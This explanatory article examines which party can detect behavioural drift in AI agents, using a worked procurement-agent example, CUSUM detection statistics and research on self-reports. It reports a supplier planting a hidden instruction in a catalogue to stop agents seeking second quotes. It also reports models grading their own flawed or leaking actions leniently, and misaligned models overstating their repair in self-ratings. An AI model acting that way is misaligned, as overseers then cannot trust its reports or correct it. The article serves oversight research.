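# Who should detect behavioural drift in an AI agent: the agent, its controller, a third-party verifier or the identity infrastructure

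## What is behavioural drift, and who could detect it?

An AI agent is a language model together with the instructions, memory, tools and permissions that let it act. Behavioural drift is a change in how an agent acts, relative to a stated baseline, that nobody with authority over the agent approved. The baseline is an earlier record or specification of the agent's behaviour. Drift is hard to notice because the agent can keep the same name, login and permissions throughout.

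Suppose a company's procurement agent handles 1,000 orders a week and should get a second quote before each purchase. In an ordinary week it skips the second quote on 1% of orders, or about ten. Then something changes and the rate rises to 3%, or about thirty, without anyone noticing. Goods still arrive, and the agent still logs in to the supplier marketplace with valid credentials. No single skipped quote proves that the agent has changed, because it was already skipping about ten a week. These numbers are invented, but *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a similar agent, which places routine reorders by itself and passes a commitment to a human director only when it exceeds a threshold, as a multi-year exclusive contract would. That director would never see a missing second quote on a routine reorder.

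Four parties might detect behavioural drift: the agent itself, the controller that runs it, an outside verifier, or the systems that issue and check its identity. Hardly any research compares all four, and most studies examine only one, so comparing them means combining findings from separate studies.

### Why the name stays while the behaviour moves

*Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) describes an agent as a language model inside a scaffold of prompts, memory modules and tool interfaces, and attributes the agent's instability to the model. The model is stateless: it retains nothing from one call to the next, so any continuity comes from text that the scaffold feeds back in. Its outputs are random draws from a probability distribution, and small differences in the wording of a prompt can produce inconsistent answers. The procurement agent's behaviour on a given day therefore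 depends on the model, the instructions, what the memory module retrieved, what the tools returned and chance.

*AI Identity*, a survey of identity standards for agents by Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), separates four things that people call an agent's identity. Model identity belongs to the trained weights. Agent identity belongs to a configured deployment, with its system prompt (the standing instructions), persona and tool grants. Workload identity picks out one running process on one host, and delegated identity is the permission to act for some person or organisation. A credential is a signed statement about an agent that others can check, such as who operates it or what it may do. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that current mechanisms authenticate the container and not the content. For example, the procurement agent's certificate shows the marketplace that a trusted company process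 is connecting, but it doesn't cover the things that determine how often that process skips quotes.

Designers of identity systems keep an agent's name fixed on purpose. *SoulAuth* (2026), an identity architecture for people and long-lived agents, requires that an agent remain the same recognised actor while its credentials rotate and its software updates, and that later changes never rewrite who did what in the past. This is sensible, because a company that gave its agent a new identity after every update would soon struggle to say which agent had placed a bad order in March. But a stable name carries little information about what is running under it. When agents keep learning after deployment, "the name outlives the substrate it named" (*Governable Individuals*, 2026). The plainest case is in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026), where an agent's directory is copied to two servers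 and both copies contain the same identifier.

### Drift against a baseline

Perrier and Bennett offer a formal definition of sameness that helps to pin drift down. An agent has attributes $a_1, \ldots, a_n$, each of which an observer can measure at different times. Its identity is the set of attributes that stay within a tolerance:

$$I = \{a_i : d(a_{i,t}, a_{i,t'}) \le \epsilon \ \text{ for all } t, t' \in T\}$$

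Here $d$ is a measure of distance, $\epsilon$ the tolerance and $T$ the set of times under consideration. For the procurement agent, let the attribute be the share of orders without a second quote and let the distance be the plain difference. The distance between the shares before and after the change is 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02, so the agent has changed if the tolerance is 0.01 but is still the same agent if the tolerance is 0.05. An observer who tracked delivery times instead would find no change. Whoever applies the formula must choose the attribute, the distance measure and the tolerance, with little established practice to guide them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists the setting of baselines and thresholds among the gaps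 in monitoring.

The formula also doesn't account for whether a change was authorised. Suppose the company decides that orders under $50 need no second quote and edits the instructions to match. The skip rate jumps, but the agent hasn't drifted. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026) separates the question of whether an agent has changed from the question of whether the change was authorised. An unauthorised person can submit a copy of an agent that keeps all its memories and behaviour, while an authorised revision can change an agent a great deal. Two proposed successors can even be identical and differ only in who had the authority to propose them. Someone looking for drift therefore needs records of both what the agent did and what its owners approved, and different parties may well hold them.

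The approval record has to stay current. NHIMG, an industry group for the identities of software and machines, advises teams to version the baseline, because otherwise healthy changes in a workflow will look like an attack. Unapproved changes can also be healthy. For example, the procurement agent might have stopped asking for second quotes on parts that only one firm makes. That is still drift under the definition used here until someone with authority reviews and accepts it.

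Behavioural drift differs from ordinary random variation. Running the same prompt many times produces different outputs, because of random sampling and the system that serves the model. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) calls this "baseline behavioural drift", a misleading name because the variation has no direction, and keeps "behavioural drift" for progressive changes in a model's responses or strategies. Skipping ten quotes one week and thirteen the next is this harmless kind of variation. How much evidence it takes to tell a real change from noise is a statistical question.

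An agent can also misbehave without drifting. If the procurement agent had skipped 3% of second quotes from its first day, comparing it with its own history would never raise an alarm, but comparing it with its instructions would reveal the fault at once. However, the comparison with instructions would also flag the agent that skips 1%, and would keep flagging it every week whether or not anything had changed. A party therefore needs both a historical record to find changes and a specification to find faults.

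Some researchers use the word more narrowly, for changes within a single run. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) compares an agent's steps with a set of correct ways to do the task. Drift begins at the first step after which the agent can no longer be following any of them. The agent may return to the task for a few steps and then leave it again. This definition suits catching a hijacked agent halfway through an order. The change in the procurement example, however, is a shift in a rate over thousands of orders, nearly all of which look fine individually.

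### Five causes of change

| Cause | What it could look like in the procurement agent |
|---|---|
| A replaced model | The model provider serves a newer model under the old name, and the newer one treats the second quote as optional. |
| An edited configuration | An engineer shortens the instructions to save money, and the sentence about second quotes goes with the rest. |
| Accumulated context or memory | After months of notes that one supplier was cheapest again, the agent stops asking the others. |
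| Changed tools or data | The quotation service starts to time out, and the agent goes ahead with the one price it has. |
| Instructions injected by an outsider | A supplier hides a line in its catalogue telling purchasing agents that they need no further quotes. |

The engineer in the second row had the right to edit the instructions, and she approved a shorter prompt. The result is still drift because nobody approved fewer quotes.

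The company may have no control over the replacement of a model, because the model provider, which trains and serves the model, is often a different firm. KuppingerCole's *your workforce already changed*, a guest post rather than a study, warns that such updates often happen silently, so the agent now running may not be the one that passed last month's compliance review.

Accumulated context is the hardest of the five to picture, because nobody has to do anything to cause it. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes an imaginary research agent that passes its review and receives its credentials. Six weeks later, without any intrusion or change to its weights, it sends more of its queries through secondary search services, sounds more certain on ambiguous questions and leaves out conflicting evidence more often.

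Evidence for this cause is limited. In Perrier and Bennett's simulated conversations, an agent's description of itself moved away from its initial prompt over time, but this doesn't show that its actions changed. *Agent Drift* (2026) puts the onset of detectable drift at a median of 73 interactions, but that figure comes from a simulation, so it doesn't show how fast deployed agents drift. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a test closer to real behaviour. It records the values an agent passes to its tools over five baseline runs and compares them, parameter by parameter, with the values it passes when memory may be biasing its choices.

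Injected instructions can change an agent's behaviour without changing anything an identity check examines. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose model, tools, credentials and software configuration all stay the same while retrieved text pulls it away from its mandate. The paper proposes that if a monitor has good enough evidence that low-trust text is steering the agent, the agent loses its right to execute trades and may only propose them, up to $1,000, for a human to decide on. This remedy doesn't depend on finding out what went wrong inside the model.

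The causes can also overlap. If the procurement agent saves the hidden catalogue line to its memory, it will keep skipping quotes even if the supplier deletes the line the next day.

### Why this is a question about identity

Behavioural drift comes up in work on agent identity because of how Otsuka and colleagues define the term. They define an AI agent's identity as the correspondence between what someone declares the agent to be and what others observe it to do, along with the degree of confidence that the two match.

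They build this in three layers. In the declaration layer, the agent or its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) states who the agent is, who authorised it and what it may do. In the observation layer, external systems record the calls the agent makes, the tools it uses and the tasks it hands to other agents. The confidence layer compares the declaration with the record to produce a probability, which is updated as evidence comes in. Unlike an ordinary credential, which is either valid or revoked, a confidence score can fall gradually, so operators get a warning before it crosses a threshold. If the procurement agent's declared scope included getting a second quote on every order, its observed record would have gone from 99% to 97%, and the score should have started to fall.

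*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a similar comparison, using a "behavioural fingerprint" built over a period of, for example, 30 days. The fingerprint might include an agent's refusal rate, average trade size and response time. In the worked example, the agent's documentation gives a response time of under 200 milliseconds, but the fingerprint shows 220. Such a mismatch raises a flag but doesn't identify the cause, which could include model drift, an overloaded server or malicious tampering.

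The three layers don't specify who observes the agent, who calculates the score or who has to act when it falls. "External systems" could mean the company's own logs, the supplier marketplace, a hired auditor or the registry that lists the agent, and each would cover a different part of the work. The marketplace, for example, has a record of the quote requests that reached it but not of the orders that should have produced one. Otsuka and colleagues offer the scheme as a framework for future research and don't present a working system. They also cite an industry survey in which organisations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern their agents while actively monitoring or securing only 47.1% of them on average. If that is roughly right, more than half of deployed agents have no observer.

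The NIST report describes the same gap in monitoring. Participants in its workshops repeatedly asked who should do the monitoring, and Rao and colleagues list this as an open question.

### The four parties, and who is missing

The agent is the first candidate because it is present at every order. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent keep a small file of its core values, style and red lines and periodically compare its behaviour with that file. The procurement agent could keep a note that every order needs a second quote and count how often it complied. That count may be unreliable once the agent has changed.

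The controller is the party with authority over the agent, and in practice this may be several parties. In *First-Class Identity for Digital Actors*, a position paper for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Saucier uses the example of a procurement agent to distinguish four roles. The agent is the subject, the entity that an identifier names. The company is the controller, with authority over the identifier and its keys. A department or internal service may be the operator, which runs the agent day to day. The beneficiary is whoever the agent acts for, perhaps the whole company or one client. Saucier warns that treating these roles as interchangeable makes auditing worse.

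Authority over an agent's behaviour is wider than authority over its identifier, so "controller" here covers the developer who built the agent, the deployer who put it to work and the user it acts for. Saucier's list includes the deployer, as controller or operator or both, and the user, usually as beneficiary, but it omits the developer. That omission matters a lot when a company buys its agent ready-made. Forrester's *Does Your 'Agent Governance' End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* points out that such a company doesn't control the agent's code, prompts or evaluations. The company can hold all the keys without knowing that the developer has rewritten the agent's instructions, while the developer, who knows about the rewrite, may never see an order.

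A third-party verifier is an auditor, evaluator or counterparty that checks the agent without running it. The company's external auditor would be one, and so would the marketplace if it checks what the agent is allowed to do before accepting a request.

Identity infrastructure means the identifiers, credentials, registries and revocation services by which others recognise an agent. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which writes identity standards, describes its area as how agents authenticate, how they get and use credentials, and how others can trace their actions to a responsible party. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF*, a service that an agent contacts needs to know which agent this is, who sent it and whether that person authorised what it is trying to do. For the procurement agent, the answers to these three questions would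 be the same before and after its change. Some designs, such as *AgentDID* (2026), also try to verify an agent's state at the moment of contact, including whether its context and capabilities are still valid, so what this infrastructure checks is still changing.

The list of four leaves out two groups that might notice drift. One is ordinary users who live with the agent's output but have no authority over it, such as the warehouse staff who unpack what it buys. The other is outsiders affected by its behaviour, here the suppliers who would have received the request for a second quote. The drift would be hard to notice in this case because second-quote requests fall only from about 990 a week to 970 across all suppliers, though a small firm that had lost most of those twenty requests would notice. Even people who notice a problem with an AI system may not report it, because reporting is too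 much trouble or they don't know that they can, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues.

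## What does a party need to tell that behaviour has changed?

To notice that the procurement agent has begun to skip more second quotes, and to do something about it, a party needs five things:

1. A trustworthy baseline: a record or specification of acceptable behaviour that nobody has quietly altered since.
2. A view of enough behaviour to tell a new rate from an unlucky week.
3. A measure that responds to the change, unlike delivery times in this case.
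4. Independence from whatever caused the change, so that the same event doesn't also corrupt the record or the judge.
5. The power to act on an alarm, or a quick way to reach somebody who has it.

A party that lacks any of these will either miss the change or notice it to no effect, so the list is a standard for judging all four parties. The amount of behaviour a party must see is the easiest of the five to calculate.

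### Counting towards an alarm

The statistical methods for detecting change come from factory quality control, where an inspector wants to know soon after a machine goes wrong but can't stop the line for every odd part. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes an early method that raised an alarm when a single measurement fell outside set limits. It was slow to catch small changes because it ignored all earlier measurements. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed CUSUM (cumulative sum), a procedure that adds up the evidence across measurements.

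CUSUM keeps a running score. Let $x_t$ be 1 if the agent skipped the second quote on order $t$ and 0 if it didn't. Let $p_0(x_t)$ be the probability of that observation under the old behaviour and $p_1(x_t)$ its probability under the new. The score after each order is

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}\right)$$

and the alarm goes off when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$.

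In the procurement example, the old skip rate is 1% and the new one is 3%. A skipped quote is three times as likely under the new behaviour, so it adds ln 3, or about 1.10, to the score. A proper order is slightly less likely under the new behaviour (97% against 99%), so it subtracts about 0.02. It therefore takes about 54 proper orders to cancel one skip. While the agent skips one order in a hundred, the score keeps falling back to zero. At 3%, a skip arrives every 33 orders or so, which is too soon for the proper orders to cancel the previous one, and the score climbs. The score has a floor at zero because a long run of proper orders would otherwise push it well below zero and delay the detection of a later change.

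How long the climb takes depends on how much an average order adds to the score after the change. This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new behaviour and the old, and its unit is the nat:

$$D = 0.03 \ln\frac{0.03}{0.01} + 0.97 \ln\frac{0.97}{0.99} \approx 0.013 \text{ nats per order}$$

With a threshold of $h = \ln(10{,}000)$, or about 9.2, the expected delay is $h/D$, or about 700 orders. By then the agent will have skipped about 21 quotes, compared with seven at the old rate.

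The threshold also sets how often false alarms occur. Veeravalli and Banerjee prove that a closely related procedure, the Shiryaev-Roberts rule, goes at least 10,000 observations on average between false alarms if its threshold is 10,000. CUSUM with $h = \ln(10{,}000)$ can never alarm sooner than that rule, because it uses only the largest term of the sum that the rule uses in full. CUSUM therefore also goes at least 10,000 orders on average between false alarms, or ten weeks at 1,000 orders a week. This guarantee is very cautious, since the true average for these rates is over a million orders, or about twenty years.

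A company that finds twenty years excessive could lower the threshold to ln(100), about 4.6. The delay would halve to about 350 orders, and the average gap between false alarms would still exceed 10,000 orders. Keeping the higher threshold makes false alarms roughly a hundred times rarer but adds only 350 orders of delay. This is consistent with the general result in *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) that, as false alarms become rare, the delay approaches the logarithm of the average time between them, divided by $D$.

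A more sophisticated procedure than CUSUM wouldn't detect a change much sooner. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that in 1971 he framed the problem as minimising the worst-case average delay for a fixed average time to a false alarm. Lorden showed that CUSUM approaches the best possible result as false alarms become rare, and later work showed that it is exactly optimal when the observations are independent and their distributions are known. A party that wants an earlier alarm has to accept more false ones, see more orders or find a measure that carries more information per order.

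### How much a party has to see

The delay is measured in orders seen, so parties that see orders at different rates wait very different lengths of time. The table uses $h = \ln(10{,}000)$ throughout and assumes a score tuned to the change being detected.

| Skip rate before and after | Orders needed | Wait if the party sees every order | Wait if it sees 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 1.5% | about 8,400 | about 8 weeks | about 16 years |
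| 1% to 3% | about 700 | about 5 days | about 70 weeks |
| 1% to 10% | about 64 | about half a day | about 6 weeks |

For the change from 1% to 3%, a party that sees every order gets an alarm in under a week. An auditor who samples one order in a hundred sees ten a week and needs about 70 weeks, during which the agent skips roughly 1,400 more quotes than it would have at the old rate. With the threshold lowered to ln(100), the auditor still needs about 35 weeks. Spot checks can catch an agent that has gone badly wrong, but they are nearly useless for detecting a small change in a rare behaviour.

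### What the calculation takes for granted

These are best-case figures. They assume that the party knows both rates, that orders are independent and that a skipped quote is visible when it happens.

Nobody knows the new rate in advance. A score tuned to 3% rises on average only if the real new rate is above about 1.8%. Below that, the score tends to fall even after the change, and only a chance run of skips will set off the alarm. *Many Steps into One* (2026) uses CUSUM to decide when an agent should stop reusing a memory. It points out that earlier analyses of wrongly tuned scores either assumed the score would still rise or only noted that the detection delay can exceed the time to a false alarm.

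An error in the baseline can instead cause false alarms. If the agent's normal rate was 2% but someone recorded it as 1%, the score would climb with no change in behaviour and trigger an alarm every few weeks. The problem is worse for free-form text, because nobody can write down the probability of every possible answer. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) makes this objection to classical CUSUM and develops methods that learn what the changed behaviour looks like as data come in. In this family of methods, the monitor places imaginary bets against the claim that nothing has changed and raises an alarm when its winnings grow large.

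Sometimes no clean baseline exists. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, had three language models keep track of budgets, stock and similar records through conversations of 100 turns, with one correct answer per turn. The models got about six answers in ten right at first, but only about one in ten after turn 20. Accuracy fell even where the questions never got harder, so the decline began before a monitor could have recorded any normal behaviour. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, which are well short of the strongest available, and stronger ones may stay accurate for longer. A monitor would still have no clean baseline wherever a decline starts at the first turn.

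Şenol also simulated how far accuracy had to drop for a monitor to detect the change within 33 turns, while aiming for false alarms in no more than 5% of unchanged conversations. Starting from an accuracy of 0.80, a monitor watching one conversation caught 80% of changes only when accuracy fell by about 0.5. Pooling six conversations allowed it to catch a drop of 0.2, and pooling eighteen a drop of 0.1. A party that sees many runs of the same agent side by side can therefore detect smaller drops.

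The independence assumption also fails easily. If the quotation service goes down for an hour, the agent may skip nine quotes in a row, which is enough to take the score from zero past 9.2. The alarm would reflect a real change during that hour, but not a lasting change in the agent's habits. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends looking for a change in how each observation depends on the ones before it, because interactions with a deployed model are rarely independent. CUSUM has been extended to dependent data, but the simple calculation above no longer gives the detection delay.

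The four parties are most likely to differ in what they can see. The calculation assumes that a party can tell immediately whether an order had a second quote. If an automated judge reads the agent's logs instead, catching 90% of skipped quotes and wrongly flagging 2% of proper orders, the change in behaviour raises the flagged share from 2.9% to 4.6%. Each order then provides about a third as much information, and the detection delay grows from 700 orders to nearly 2,000. A party that sees only invoices has no information about second quotes, so it would never detect the change.

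### Measures that respond, and measures that don't

A party can have a good baseline and full visibility and still measure the wrong thing. In Şenol's long conversations, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 0.61 in the first five turns to 0.08 in the last twenty. Meanwhile, a stability score, which compares several answers to the same question, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, so a dashboard that displayed stability would have shown a slight improvement. A score for logical coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. The model had formed a mistaken view of the accounts and was reasoning from it consistently.

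The Agent Stability Index, which *Agent Drift* introduced in January 2026, is meant to avoid this by combining twelve measures. They fall into four groups: response consistency (30% of the index), tool use (25%), coordination between agents (25%) and behavioural boundaries, such as error patterns and how often humans step in (20%). Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. An agent's first 20 interactions serve as the baseline, and the index is an average over rolling windows of 50 interactions. It signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

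Because the index covers so many measures, it can miss a change in one behaviour. Skipped quotes would show up mainly in two of the tool measures, which track how often the agent uses each tool and in what order. If both fell from 1 to 0 and the other measures held steady, the index would drop only to 0.83, which would not trigger an alarm. The baseline is also too short to capture rare behaviour reliably. An agent that skips 1% of quotes has an 82% chance of skipping none in its first 20 orders, and one that skips 3% has a 54% chance.

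The paper dates the onset of drift from when the index first falls below 0.85, well before the alarm at 0.75. The median onset was 73 interactions across 847 simulated workflows, in which the researcher's own model of agent behaviour generated the decline.

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, changing one thing at a time. They gave each model the same external state, which was a written persona and three memories of having resisted pressure to cut corners. Each model then faced 96 multiple-choice problems from twelve regulated fields. In one example, the agent had to decide whether to skip a required check when a manager was in a hurry. Before each problem, the researchers asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. After it decided, they challenged the decision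 and recorded its final choice. With four versions of the set-up and five repetitions of each problem, there were 5,760 runs.

The design includes a good noise check. Kang and colleagues ran each unchanged agent twice and found that its compliance rate moved by at most 0.8 percentage points. They then compared models:

| Models exchanged | Difference in compliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash (93.8%) and Gemma4-31B (97.1%) | 3.3 points | 0.7 to 6.2 |
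| Gemma4-31B (97.1%) and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (94.5%) | 2.5 points | 0.1 to 5.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (93.8%) and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (94.5%) | 0.7 points | −1.8 to 3.5 |

Two of the three exchanges changed behaviour by more than chance would explain, though one interval only just excludes zero and the researchers did not correct for testing several pairs. If a company moved its agent from Gemma to GLM and left every file unchanged, the rate of violations under pressure would roughly double, from 2.9% to 6.2%. CUSUM with the threshold used above would need about 630 decisions under pressure to detect the change.

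The agents' promises beforehand did not help detect a change in behaviour, because their ratings were high from the start. A separate model rated each stated commitment from 1 to 5, and every model tested scored at least 4 in every run, including the runs that ended in a violation. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a more specific question might have separated the models better.

Kang and colleagues credit Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) with showing that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed substantially between versions, so a service that looked the same could drift unnoticed. The later experiment adds a controlled comparison in which the deployer's files stay fixed and only the model changes.

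A geometric measure in Tanner's *Measuring What Persists* (June 2026) shows how a measurement can mislead in both directions. Tanner studied Ada, a research agent built on Claude Sonnet with a 4,200-token description of its values and voice. He put three fixed questions to Ada 50 times each and compared the openings of the replies. The distance between two sets of replies was the square root of their Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 0.833 when they don't overlap. The three distances between the sets form a triangle, and a single number called its magnitude summarises its size.

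Test materials can produce a change that looks like drift. When Tanner lengthened Ada's context by repeating one block of filler text, the magnitude fell by a small but statistically significant amount, from 1.604 to about 1.59. With varied filler, the triangle didn't change at all up to 150,000 tokens, and Tanner withdrew the original interpretation.

It also missed a much larger change. When Tanner removed Ada's identity description, the triangle stayed exactly the same size, because the three questions drew completely different openings from one another with or without the description. Comparing replies to the same question with and without the description worked better, giving distances from 0.28 to 0.83 across seven questions. Counting the different openings also worked better. On one question, Ada opened its reply in 55 different ways in 200 attempts, while the model without the description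 used only one. For detecting drift, the useful comparison is between an agent's current answers to a question and its earlier answers to the same question.

### Can a hash stand for behaviour?

It would be convenient to boil an agent's behaviour down to a short code that anyone could store and compare. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* proposes such a code, an "identity hash" of the agent's average behaviour:

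$$H(A) = \text{hash}\left(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\mathcal{B}(A)(x)\right]\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{B}(A)(x)$ is the probability distribution of agent $A$'s responses to input $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over a standard set of probing inputs $\mathcal{D}$. To check for drift, someone sends the agent the probes again, hashes the responses, counts the bits that differ from the stored hash and raises an alarm if there are too many.

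Nobody can observe the average directly. A tester sees only a sample of responses, which varies even if the agent's behaviour doesn't. In the simplest version, the tester counts skipped quotes in 1,000 orders and hashes the count. Two batches from an agent with an unchanged 1% skip rate will give the same count only about 9% of the time, so the hash will change about 91% of the time even though the behaviour hasn't. Larger batches make this worse because there are more possible counts. With 100,000 orders in each batch, the counts match less than 1% of the time.

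The number of differing bits between two ordinary cryptographic hashes doesn't show how much behaviour has changed. These hashes are designed so that any change to the input, however small, flips about half of the bits. If a recorded count rose from 10 to 11, the hash would change about as much as if it had risen to 500. This sensitivity suits files, whose contents don't vary between readings, and makes configuration hashes useful to identity infrastructure, but it suits behaviour poorly because behaviour does vary between readings.

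Rounding before hashing helps only a little. If the tester rounds the skip rate to the nearest whole per cent, an agent near 1.0% will usually give the same hash each time, but one whose true rate is 1.5% will flip between two hashes about half the time. A hash built to give similar codes to similar inputs would make the bit count meaningful. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* doesn't specify one, and its published software doesn't implement the hash. Such a code would still be a compressed measure of distance and, like any other distance measure, would need a threshold set against the noise.

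The same paper's definition of continuity is a better starting point. It requires the Kullback-Leibler divergence between an agent's earlier and later behaviour to stay below a tolerance. Comparing a week with ten skipped quotes in 1,000 to a week with thirteen gives a divergence of about 0.0004. Comparing ten with thirty gives about 0.009, some 24 times as much. Because a distance like this grows with the size of the change, a tester can measure how much it varies in repeated runs of an unchanged agent and set the tolerance above that, as Kang and colleagues did with compliance rates. But Tanner warns that distances estimated from 50 replies come out too high, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence becomes infinite if something the agent used to do is missing from the later sample. The Jensen-Shannon divergence has a maximum, so it always stays finite.

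### Independence and the power to act

These calculations assume that whatever changed the agent didn't also change the monitor. If the agent keeps its own tally of second quotes, a hidden instruction to stop asking for them could also make it record that it asked. If the company reviews the logs with a second model rented from the same provider, a single update might change both models. Monitoring more orders won't fix this, because the error is the same in every order.

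Whether a source of evidence is independent depends on what caused the change in behaviour. The quotation service's log is a good check on a replaced model, since the agent's model has no part in writing it, but a poor check when the service itself has broken, because the failure that makes the agent skip quotes may also leave gaps in the log. A party can therefore be well placed to detect one of the five causes and badly placed to detect another.

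Kang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of check: the agent's own report, a separate model acting as judge, and a fixed procedure that compares decisions with known correct answers. Their experiment used a separate model as judge and gave it the correct answers. A judge that never changes keeps the scoring constant, but they acknowledge that it may still favour some models' writing styles. A fixed procedure could check for second quotes, since a short program could match each order to the quote requests that preceded it. It is harder to write a program that judges whether a response was honest or a risk acceptable. Tanner's study shows how easily a check can lose its independence, since Ada contributed to the research that measured it and Tanner personally scored the quality of its answers.

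*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), which runs CUSUM on records of agents' actions, argues that detection is worthwhile only if something acts on it. In the procurement example, a party that sees every order gets its alarm after about 14 extra skipped quotes. If nobody acts on the alarm for three weeks, the agent skips another 60. Past a certain point, a company gains more from answering alarms faster than from detecting drift sooner.

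Responding well also requires finding the cause, but a CUSUM alarm shows only that behaviour changed and roughly when. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* cites earlier work on tracing failures after the event, which identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the responsible step only 14.2% of the time. A controller can suspend the agent before investigating, while a supplier who notices the missing requests can't suspend the agent or investigate it.

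A drift detector can send its alarm to the agent itself. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a detector that needs no access to the model's internals, tried this by adding a warning to 20 prompts that invited bad behaviour, such as destructive commands or invented history. The warning had a modest effect that varied with the kind of behaviour. The detector's accuracy figures come from 100 hand-written prompts, with no long-run study of real users, so we don't know how well it would work on an agent that has been placing orders for months.

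## Can an agent notice its own drift?

The procurement agent is present at every order, so it could in principle catch a skipped quote before anyone else. It can check itself in four ways:

1. It can compare its files with a signed copy. When the company approves the agent, it signs a configuration hash of the agent's files and settings. At the start of each session the agent runs a program that hashes the current files, verifies the signature and compares the two hashes.
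2. It can grade its recent actions against a written specification. Each evening it rereads the day's orders, looks for a second quote on each one and counts the failures.
3. It can answer questions about its own tendencies, such as how often it would skip a quote under a tight deadline. Someone records the answers and asks again later.
4. It can report its own violations after each task, if its developer has trained it to do so.

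The file comparison is the most dependable of the four methods because an ordinary program does it, while the other three depend on the model's judgement. But it covers only files, and it only happens if the agent runs it. If the instruction to run the check is in the file that someone edited, the edit can remove that instruction too.

### Grading its own work

Models rate an action more leniently when the conversation shows it as their own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on coding and computer-use tasks. A model rated an action either right after producing it or in a new conversation, where the same action appeared in a user's message.

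Software tests could settle which code patches worked. When the model rated patches in a fresh conversation, it scored a working patch above a broken one in 99% of random pairs. The figure fell to 89% when the model rated its patch in the same reply that produced it, and to 92% when it did so in the following turn. The models raised their ratings most for broken patches, the ones a monitor needs to catch.

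Another test resembles the procurement agent's hidden catalogue line. Khullar and colleagues planted instructions to write insecure code in the comments of code files, and kept only the patches in which the model had followed them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it was presented as the model's own. In an email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when it had leaked them itself. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

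Telling a model outright that it had written something made little difference. The bias came mostly from where the action appeared in the conversation, which suggests that the company could easily reduce it by having the same model review the day's orders in a new conversation. The review wouldn't help if the model itself had come to treat second quotes as optional.

### Asking an agent about its tendencies

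In January 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further on new examples) to make risky decisions or write insecure code. The examples showed this behaviour without describing it, but the models could later describe it themselves, according to the summary in Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*.

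Vaugrante and colleagues then tested whether a model's self-description changes when its behaviour changes, and changes back when the behaviour is reversed. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions, both known to make models harmful well beyond the training topic. Next, they fine-tuned the models again on correct versions of the same material. At each stage they gave the model 320 provocative prompts, kept the worst of ten answers to each, and separately asked the model to rate itself on traits such as harmless or harmful.

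Self-ratings broadly followed behaviour, with a correlation of 0.79 across 15 models, but they improved more than behaviour did after the correction. Among the trivia models, harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.71 after the bad training and 0.43 after the correction, while self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The gap came mainly from the two smaller models. A company that relied on self-ratings would have thought the repair nearly complete.

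These models also didn't report that they had changed. The researchers found the change by comparing answers from different stages.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked whether such answers are about the particular model. They measured 12 model configurations on nine evaluations, including flattery, lying under pressure and breaking policies while using tools. Each evaluation had many conditions, and the model had to predict how often it would show the behaviour in each one. For flattery, the conditions were exam subjects, and the measured rate was how often the model gave up a correct answer when a user pushed back.

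| What the researchers asked | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, with its measured record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about capable AI agents in general, with the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, with the exact questions | 0.35 |

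A model's account of itself was no better a guide to its behaviour than its account of AI agents in general. Models also gave estimates of harmful behaviour that were about 15 percentage points lower when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Frontier models did no better than small ones at identifying their own tendencies. This is a problem for using self-reports to detect drift, because there is no reason for an answer about AI agents in general to change when one agent's behaviour does.

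Training might help an agent notice its own drift. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data, and that their predictions adapted when their behaviour changed. Blandfort and Pawar got a weaker result. Training a model on its own record improved narrow predictions but also changed its behaviour, so its predictions partly described how it had behaved before the training.

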